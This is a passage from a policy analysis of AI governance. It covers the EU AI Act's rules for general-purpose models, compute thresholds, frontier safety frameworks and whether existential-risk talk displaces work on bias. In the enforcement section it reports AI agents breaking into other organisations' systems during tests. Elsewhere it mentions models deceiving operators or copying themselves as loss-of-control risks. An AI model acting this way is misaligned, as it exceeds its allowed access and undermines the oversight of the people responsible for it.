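| 2024 | Final Act | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for those with systemic risk |

The Slovenian draft came from the Council, where national governments negotiate. Under Article 52a of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system under the law. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the reasoning that these systems have no intended purpose. This follows logically from grading risk by use, since a system with no stated use gets no grade and so no duties apply to it, however many people it affects.

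In May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, the French presidency proposed deleting the exemption, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The EU was therefore already considering general-purpose AI before ChatGPT. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), dated 25 November, five days before the release, sets out the Council's eventual position. It applied the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use in high-risk ways, but only after the Commission had worked out how to adapt those requirements. Providers could also avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith.

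BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, objected that broad rules for general-purpose AI went against the logic of a risk-based law. It was right that the rules did not fit the original scheme, but that scheme relied on sellers knowing a system's purpose before they sold it, and nobody knew this about general-purpose systems.

The European Parliament moved furthest from that assumption. Its June 2023 text required developers of foundation models, its term for broadly trained models that others can adapt, to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts, document their work and register the model. A note by the Council of the EU (2024) records that by late October, after four rounds of talks, negotiators had settled many of the easier points but not the rules for foundation models. In November, France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving these models to codes of conduct.

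The compromise of December 2023 sets two tiers of duties. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test those models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. *GPAI models* reproduces most of these duties from Articles 53 and 55. Most are operative provisions because they name a party and an act that an official can check, although "reduce the risks" is much less specific.

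### A firm that screens CVs with a chatbot

Suppose an accountancy firm with 80 employees pastes applicants' CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and interviews the people the chatbot ranks highest. The chatbot runs on a model above the systemic-risk threshold, and the company that trained the model also sells the chatbot. The EU's 2021 proposal already listed recruitment as a high-risk use, including AI intended for "screening or filtering applications" (quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*).

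| Text | What the developer owes | What the accountancy firm owes |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 proposal | To design the chatbot so that people know they are talking to a machine | Probably nothing specific to recruitment |
| November 2021 draft | The same, at most | All the duties of a high-risk provider |
| Final Act | Both tiers of duties for the model, and transparency duties for the chatbot | Probably the duties of a high-risk provider, from December 2027 |

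Under the 2021 proposal, the developer could truthfully reply that it had not sold a recruitment tool, and the firm could reply that it was only a user. A user who changed the purpose of a high-risk system took over the provider's duties, but the chatbot was not already high-risk. On the most natural reading, an applicant whom the chatbot unfairly rejected could not hold anyone to the high-risk rules, although discrimination and data protection law still applied.

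The Slovenian draft closed this gap by treating the firm as the provider. The firm would have had to sign a declaration that the system met every requirement, keep it for ten years and accept responsibility for it. One requirement concerned the quality of the training data, which the accountancy firm had never seen. The firm could not honestly sign the declaration, so it would have had to either stop using the chatbot or sign dishonestly.

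The final Act is better, but less so than the developer's long list of duties suggests. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider. This probably includes the accountancy firm, although a lawyer could argue that typing a request into a chatbot does not change its purpose. The company that sold the chatbot must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The company can therefore withhold the help the firm needs most by adding a sentence to its terms of service. The AI Now Institute and its co-authors warned about this kind of disclaimer in 2023.

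The Act suits a software company better. A company that builds a recruitment product on the same model is clearly the provider of that product, and the model's developer must give it documentation. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a channel through which such companies can complain to the Commission if the documentation does not arrive. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties on models, so a rejected job applicant cannot use it to complain that the developer failed to document or test the model properly.

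The timing is also odd, because the rules for models were missing from the Act's first draft but took effect first, in August 2025. The duties for recruitment systems apply only from 2 December 2027, after a delay that the EU agreed in 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Until then, the developer is responsible for the model's broad risks, but nobody has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements for the hiring.

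The firm can still test the chatbot for gender bias. It could take 1,000 real CVs, make two copies of each, differing only in whether the first name is a man's or a woman's, and run all 2,000 through the chatbot. If the chatbot shortlisted 300 of the men's versions and 220 of the women's, the gap would be far too large to be chance. This test needs no access to the underlying model, so a use-based rule can reasonably require it of any employer. But the firm cannot fix any bias it finds, and it would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the chatbot.

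The case for use-based rules therefore partly holds for general-purpose models. The developer's tests for dangerous capabilities would never reveal that this firm's prompt disadvantages women, but the firm's test would miss the model's ability to help someone break into a bank.

### The guidance that fills in the law

The Act states its duties on models briefly, and two non-binding texts from July 2025 explain them. The Commission's guidelines, adopted on 18 July, cover who has these duties. The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts with about a thousand participants, covers how to fulfil them. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) treats the two as parts of one package.

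The guidelines replace a vague definition with a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if it took more operations to train, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

Under the guidelines, a company that adapts somebody else's model takes on the duties of a model provider only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning a large model on 50,000 CVs would take less than a ten-thousandth of that amount. The rule spares small companies duties they could not meet, but it also treats changes that use little computing power as minor, even though someone can strip the safety training from an open model for very little money.

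The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, a kind of checkable record that early ethics codes usually lacked. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires developers to write a framework for managing a specified list of risks, get outside evaluation in most cases, and report to the AI Office before release. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

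Signing is voluntary, but the Act gives the Code some legal weight. Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a formal standard exists. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties but must show that it complies in some other adequate way.

According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, so a purely voluntary code would have placed no obligations on it.

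### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

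The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data, which is one of the Act's simplest requirements and had applied for a year. Some of these companies may have been relying on the extra time, until August 2027, that the Act allows for models released before August 2025.

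A harder case arose in the summer, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what had changed since. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

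Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around this exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The dispute exposes a weakness that model-based rules share with use-based ones. Both tend to begin to apply when someone sells or uses a product, but a highly capable model can do damage before anyone has bought it.

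The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. An open letter that Uuk summarises objects that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluations and computing power. The objection is fair, because a safety report that only the provider can verify gives little more assurance than a promise.

### Computing power as a measure of risk

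The Act needs some way to decide which models belong in the upper tier. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model presumably belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, meaning individual sums on numbers with decimal points. A common approximation for large language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 and exceed it.

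Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, released in February 2025. The threshold was set at about half the estimate for GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, and Grok-3's estimate is 46 times the threshold. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold, so a tier meant for exceptional models had come to cover large models in general.

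The threshold also misses capable models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the slowest rate in that range, the requirement would halve about 3.2 times between March 2023 and December 2026, and matching GPT-4 would take roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the threshold. This extrapolates from older data on how well models predict text, so it is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities.

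DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the threshold. The presumption would therefore not apply to the model, although DeepSeek claimed that it performed about as well as the leading closed models of the day.

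In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concludes from problems like these that the relationship between computing power and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. The figure for training leaves out the computing power a model uses to answer questions, and it does not reflect who can use the model or what tools it has. A model with access to a company's email can do harm that the same model in a plain chat window cannot.

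Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts and measure it cheaply, and the bills for chips and electricity make it fairly hard to fake. Tests of dangerous capabilities have none of these advantages. The threshold also spares small companies, since the European Commission estimates that training at this scale costs tens of millions of euros.

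The Act mostly uses the computing-power threshold as Heim and Koessler would like. In a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, EU lawmakers called computing power only one of the relevant approximations of capability. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can put a smaller model in the upper tier because of its abilities or its number of users. These exceptions make the threshold defensible, provided the AI Office has enough staff to find the smaller models that belong in the upper tier.

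The Commission can also change the threshold, but it is unclear whether to raise or lower it. The Act defines the upper tier by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold should rise as those models improve and a model like GPT-4 falls behind. But a model that can help a novice make a weapon remains just as helpful after better models appear. As training becomes more efficient, similar models can be built with less compute, so the threshold should fall to catch them.

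### What the OECD, NIST and WHO added

Three widely used pieces of soft law also appeared before chatbots spread, or just as they began to, and their publishers have since updated or extended them. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary method for organisations. WHO is the World Health Organization.

| Original | Later text | Main addition | Level |
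|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Revision of May 2024 | Means to override, repair or retire a system that behaves badly | Aspiration |
| NIST risk framework (January 2023) | Generative AI Profile (July 2024) | Twelve risks and more than 200 suggested actions | Many operative provisions |
| WHO guidance on AI for health (2021) | Guidance on large multi-modal models (January 2024) | More than 40 recommendations, addressed to governments, developers and others | Some operative provisions |

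The OECD gave the emergence of general-purpose and generative AI as a reason for revising its 2019 principles. The original text already asked for systems to be safe under foreseeable misuse, so it never depended entirely on a system's intended purpose. The revised text covers uses outside that purpose more explicitly. It also asks for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The sentence does not specify who must build these mechanisms or how to tell whether they work. An auditor could do little with it, although a legislator could turn it into a firm duty by making developers responsible and specifying a test.

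Under NIST's 2023 framework, an organisation starts by describing a system's context and intended purpose, which is easy for a loan-scoring tool but hard for a general-purpose chatbot. NIST's later Generative AI Profile adds risks that the technology poses in almost any setting, such as "confabulation", in which a model states false things confidently, and easier access to information about weapons.

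The 2023 framework advised that development should stop safely when a system poses unacceptable risks, but this was an aspiration for most organisations because they had no procedure for following it. The Profile is more precise and suggests that organisations prepare a plan for halting the development or deployment of such a system. A reviewer can check compliance by asking to see the plan. But each organisation still decides what counts as unacceptable, and NIST cannot make anyone adopt the Profile.

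WHO kept the six ethical principles from its 2021 guidance, such as protecting autonomy and promoting safety, but changed how it assigned responsibility. The 2024 guidance divides responsibility among the developer that trains a model, the company that turns it into a service, and the hospital or clinic that uses it. This is probably the most useful of the three updates for drafters, because it still addresses medical uses while also giving the developer responsibilities.

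Some of WHO's recommendations to governments are quite firm. It wants independent third parties to audit models after release when health services use them on a large scale, and it wants the results published with separate figures for groups such as older or disabled people. It would be clear whether a government had introduced such audits. The advice to developers is often softer. For instance, WHO says they should involve patients and health workers from an early stage, but doesn't specify how many or how much influence they should have.

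None of these updates contains an operative provision about AGI or superintelligence. They responded to products that people were already using, which supports the sceptics' prediction that organisations will revise their guidance when new systems arrive. But the OECD took five years to revise its guidance, and WHO published its update 14 months after the release of ChatGPT. Until then, a clinic consulting WHO's 2021 guidance would have found sound principles but no advice on chatbots that invent references.

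### Guidance written for the most capable models

Other texts start from the models rather than their uses. In October 2023 the G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which lists 11 actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. These include testing by outsiders, public reports on what a system can and cannot do, and protection against theft of the model. The code also lists risks from models that copy themselves or train other models, so it covers some behaviour that people usually associate with AGI, although it does not use the term.

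The code's commitments vary in how specific they are. Outsiders can check whether a developer has published a report on a system's limits, but not whether it has taken "appropriate measures" to reduce risks, because the developer decides what is appropriate. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code that lets outsiders compare what companies claim to do, but companies take part voluntarily and write their own answers.

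The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

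That is an operative provision, with a named party, an act and a deadline for the framework. Its main weakness is that every company sets its own thresholds. Two companies could both keep their word even if one promised to stop when its model might help kill a thousand people and the other only when its model might help kill a million.

Under a typical framework, the developer first picks a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. It then chooses tests that should reveal the ability and runs them as its models improve. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must add certain safeguards before going further, such as stronger protection against theft and filters on what users can ask. The developer can do all this without predicting what customers will do with the model, and the same procedure works for later models.

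Developers may not follow the frameworks when doing so would hurt their business. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. A rewritten version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

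A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one does not, the careless one may reach the most dangerous capabilities first. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, so it could have made the same argument then. The main difference is that by 2026 it had far more to lose by stopping. Anthropic also still decides whether its lead is significant, much as it was up to OpenAI to decide when its promise to step aside applied.

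When OpenAI revised its own framework in April 2025, it also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company's caution therefore depends partly on the other's, and a single careless competitor could lead both to loosen their requirements.

The new policy commits Anthropic to publishing risk reports and a roadmap for its safety work, and outsiders can check whether it does. Anthropic also made the change openly. But the revised rule on pausing is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which make no exception for a company that is behind.

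The EU's Code of Practice includes a similar promise that may be firmer. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to keep developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, and neither can remove the promise by editing its own policy. A company that withdrew from the Code would still have to satisfy the AI Office that it met the Act's duties in another way. However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the strictness of the promise will depend on how willing the AI Office is to reject criteria that are too loose.

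## Whether attention to advanced AI changes which risks are addressed

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must assess four risks from their most capable models: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination was on the list in the first draft but not in the final text. In February 2025 the British government announced that its institute for testing advanced AI would not focus on bias. Legal scope, lobbying and national security probably explain both changes better than attention to extreme risks does, although concern about those risks may have made the decisions easier to defend. The changes still appear to match what critics of "doomsday" talk had predicted, that attention to catastrophe would push out harms people already suffer.

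### Two opposite worries

The best-known version of the prediction is Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for AI, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argues that talk of such a machine lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

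Four months later, more than 100 organisations told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that his AI summit at Bletchley Park was a "missed opportunity". Connected by Data, which coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, describes it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech* (2023). In the letter, as quoted by UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, the signatories called the summit "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks when millions of people were feeling AI's harms "in the here and now". They also complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected. This is a separate complaint, because a summit devoted entirely to bias could still invite only technology companies.

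The distraction claim is that when catastrophic or future risks get more attention, present harms get less than they otherwise would have. A fall in present harms' share of attention does not prove this. Suppose a ministry has ten people working on AI, eight of them on present harms. After a summit on advanced AI, it hires ten more, two of them to work on present harms. The share working on present harms falls from 80% to 50%, but the number rises from eight to ten. The claim holds in this case only if the ministry would have hired more than two people to work on present harms without the summit.

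The opposite worry is that guidance which omits advanced AI leaves out loss of control and mass misuse. *Nature and the machines* raises a similar worry in reply to *Nature*, arguing that the journal failed to consider the consequences of being wrong. *Big bang, low bar* weighs the severity of a harm against its probability, much as the Asilomar principles do.

That is a reason to include catastrophic risks in some codes, but it does not show that including them has no drawbacks. Both worries could be justified. The second is almost true by definition for a checklist, since an auditor asks only about what is on it. Leaving out catastrophic risks matters much less in a hospital's code than in one that frontier developers follow.

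In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 essay for TIME, Brauner and Chan rejected the choice between addressing AI's current problems and preventing extinction. They argued that work on current problems could also help prevent extinction. That is plausible for measures such as incident reporting, but it does not help a funder who has to choose between a study of biased hiring and a study of bioweapons.

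### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim most directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

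Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, except for a control group that saw none. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third's about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

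Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing a given harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
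| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* (5-point scale) | Not reported | +0.25* (5-point), +0.31 (10-point) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* (5-point) | Not reported | +0.12 (5-point), +0.14 (10-point) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Not reported | +0.36 (10-point) | +0.07 (10-point) |
| Impact of immediate harm | Not reported | −0.42 (10-point) | +0.11 (10-point) |

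If existential headlines distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows would be negative, but only one is, a fall of 0.42 points. That fall just missed significance after correction for multiple testing, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none of them were true, about three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

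That does not rule out a small effect. The p-value for the third study's 0.11-point rise implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true change could be a fall of nearly 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. A fall as large as the one in the second study is unlikely. Participants in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing immediate harms.

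The experiments have other limits. Five headlines are much less exposure than years of news coverage, and participants answered soon after reading them. Participants could also rate every risk highly. Hoes and Gilardi asked some of them to rank the risks as well, which comes closer to measuring priorities, but their main article reports results for the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is suitably cautious, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

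The third study partly replicated the first two, but was run by the same team. A later message test with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), found that public concern rises when messages are about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. It also argued that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise people. Trippenbach, Scala and their colleagues work for campaign and policy organisations, so they were looking for messages that would help them. If they are right, campaigners who fear catastrophe have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

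### From public opinion to drafts and budgets

Survey participants can worry about both biased hiring and bioweapons, but drafting committees have limited time and funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that covers the dispute, interprets the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulation as an open question. For the opposing view, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

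*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the institutional version of the distraction argument into two steps. First, talk of existential risk must cause some effect, such as hype and investment in AI or more prominence for technology executives. Second, that effect must draw attention away from present harms. According to the paper, both steps are doubtful in the case of investment. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom and may also have caused the rise in talk of existential risk, and more investment does not necessarily mean less work on reducing present harms. The paper finds the argument stronger when executives resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves, or when someone talks only about future systems and explicitly plays down current harms.

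When the HLEG cut AGI back to a footnote in its guidelines, it also moved present concerns out of the main chapters. If AGI had been taking space from those concerns, they should have gained space from the cut. One document cannot establish a rule, but in this case a reluctance to be specific seems to have weakened the treatment of both subjects.

### How discrimination left the EU's compulsory list

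The Code of Practice is a better case because its drafters published several versions within eight months.

| Version | Main list of risks | Discrimination and other fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination | Discrimination is on the main list |
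| Second draft, December 2024 | A main list, plus a second tier of additional risks to consider | Discrimination stays on the main list, and other rights are in the second tier |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Discrimination joins the others on an optional list |
| Final version, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but need to assess only those they judge to be systemic |

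Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* criticised the third draft for this change, and the Act's lead negotiators wrote a public letter to the Commission. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, raised the most detailed objections in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

For each compulsory risk on the main list, the third draft required a developer to define levels of severity, decide which level was unacceptable, and have a process for withholding a model that reached it, which CDT compares to setting red lines. The developer could decide not to select an optional risk, and outside assessors did not have to examine risks that the developer had not identified. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil-society groups warned that companies building products on a model might not receive information about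 the risks its developer had left out.

The drafters' first reason was that a systemic risk must arise from "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that can help design a pathogen has such a capability, but a model need not be advanced to favour men's CVs. Their second reason was that risks such as discrimination were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including data protection and online platform laws.

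The first reason has a basis in the Act, which defines systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. CDT calls this reading too narrow and notes that the definition explicitly includes harm to fundamental rights. Its best argument accepts the drafters' test that a systemic risk must be specific to those capabilities. Research on African American English found that larger models understood the dialect better but could be more prejudiced against people who use it. If prejudice increases with scale, at least some discrimination comes from what makes these models advanced.

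The second reason is weaker. CDT notes that most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, not to the models inside them. It also notes that the platform law requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Until the Act's delayed duties for recruitment begin in December 2027, a chatbot's model could disadvantage women in thousands of firms at once without the Code automatically requiring its developer to assess that risk.

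There is some evidence that attention to advanced AI caused the change. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes the principle that measures should be stricter for "uncertain risks of severe harm", which gives risks such as bioweapons priority over risks such as biased hiring. Bengio, who has warned prominently about loss of control, chaired one of the code's four working groups.

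But those concerns were already present in the first draft, which listed discrimination alongside loss of control. Bengio's own 2025 Safety Report also covers bias and privacy at length. The third draft had a shorter list overall and dropped discrimination, but not to make room for another catastrophic risk. By then, automated AI research, a particular worry for people who expect superintelligence, no longer had its own entry either.

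Pressure from companies could explain that. The third draft also required developers to publish less about their safety work. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, who said that model providers had obtained "important concessions". He also said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final version. However, not all companies wanted the resulting list of risks. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, commenting on the third draft, objected that the selected risks would shut out smaller developers, but welcomed regular updates that would let companies concentrate on more immediate concerns.

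The Act's wording did not change between November 2024, when discrimination was on the list, and March 2025, when it was optional. The law therefore explains which risks were easiest to remove, but not why the drafters removed them then. Between those dates, the drafters received 336 responses to the second draft, and they had set out to simplify the text. Most likely, some of those responses asked for a shorter list, and the legal definition gave the drafters a principled way to shorten it. An interest in catastrophic risk may have made them more willing to accept that reading.

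### What the British institute stopped covering

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, when talk of existential risk was at its height. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* still promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. This counts against the distraction claim, which implies that bias would receive less attention at such a time.

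The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas that early tests would probably cover:

- abilities that criminals or hostile states could use, for example in cyberattacks or weapons
- effects on society, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and damage to democracy
- the strength of a model's safeguards
- abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators

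On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Instead, it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would have a new team for criminal misuse.

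Ministers presented this as hardly a change. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, the technology secretary said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said its focus had been on security from the start. That may describe most of the work it had done, but its founding documents included a promise to test for bias, so the government at least withdrew that promise.

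Outside experts saw a real change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. The AI Now Institute had often criticised talk of existential risk, but its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* described a turn towards defence and national security.

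That explanation fits the details better than the idea that future risks drew attention away from present ones. Fraud and child sexual abuse images are present harms, and the institute gained a new team to study them while it stopped working on bias. So the government was choosing between kinds of harm, not between present and future harms. It did keep one risk associated with advanced AI. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. But the institute's remit had included this risk alongside bias since 2023, so it cannot by itself explain why the government dropped bias.

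Politics probably explains the timing. Labour had replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and made economic growth its priority, and the government announced an agreement with Anthropic the same day it announced the new name. Fortune (2025) reported the change in the context of American pressure to be less risk-averse about AI. A government that wanted to please Washington had a reason to keep weapons and crime but drop bias and speech, which the Trump administration treated as political subjects.

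Even a focus on immediate risks would not necessarily have preserved the work on bias. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a House of Lords committee's view that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. The committee's examples of near-term security risks were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation, terrorist content and disinformation. The institute's new remit follows that advice fairly closely but still leaves out discrimination.

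A stronger version of the distraction claim is that years of warnings about catastrophe may have taught officials to rank risks by their worst possible outcome. Bias would usually rank below catastrophic risks on that measure, because it does small or moderate harm to many people and rarely kills anyone. Kyle justified the remit by pointing to "the most serious risks", but no published document shows how much ranking risks this way influenced the decision.

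Kyle also wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, through a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on testing and certifying AI. The scheme offered up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute has £360 million of government money, about 900 times as much. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, plus £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

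The comparison is a little unfair, because testing frontier models is expensive and equality regulators also work on discrimination. The comparison shows that the government spends far more on security than on fairness, but not that it would have spent more on fairness if it had worried less about weapons.

The institute still does some work on social effects. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report lists AI that manipulates people and the wider effects of AI's spread through society among its research areas. In June 2026, UK AISI also advertised for staff to join a team on societal impacts, in *Research Engineer*. So the government may have narrowed the institute's work less than its press release suggested.

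### Which risks appear on lists

Classifications of AI risk often cover present harms, which suggests that attention to advanced AI has not pushed these harms out of the literature. The first edition of the AI Risk Repository (2024) combined 43 earlier classifications and recorded how many covered each of seven domains.

| Domain | Example | Share of classifications that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | A system pursues goals that conflict with human ones | 76% |
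| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Job losses, concentrated power | 73% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | A tool rejects qualified women | 71% |
| Privacy and security | A model reveals personal data | 68% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons | 68% |
| Misinformation | A chatbot states false things | 44% |
| Human-computer interaction | People rely on AI too much | 41% |

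The domains are broad, and the first includes ordinary unreliability as well as loss of control. In the repository's narrower categories, 63% of classifications cover unfair discrimination, 54% cover cyberattacks and weapons, and 46% cover AI that pursues its own goals. Only 12% cover the loss of a shared sense of reality when large amounts of AI content enter the information people rely on, and 2% cover the welfare and rights of AI itself. The average classification covers about a third of the narrower categories, so omissions are normal regardless of which risks concern its compilers.

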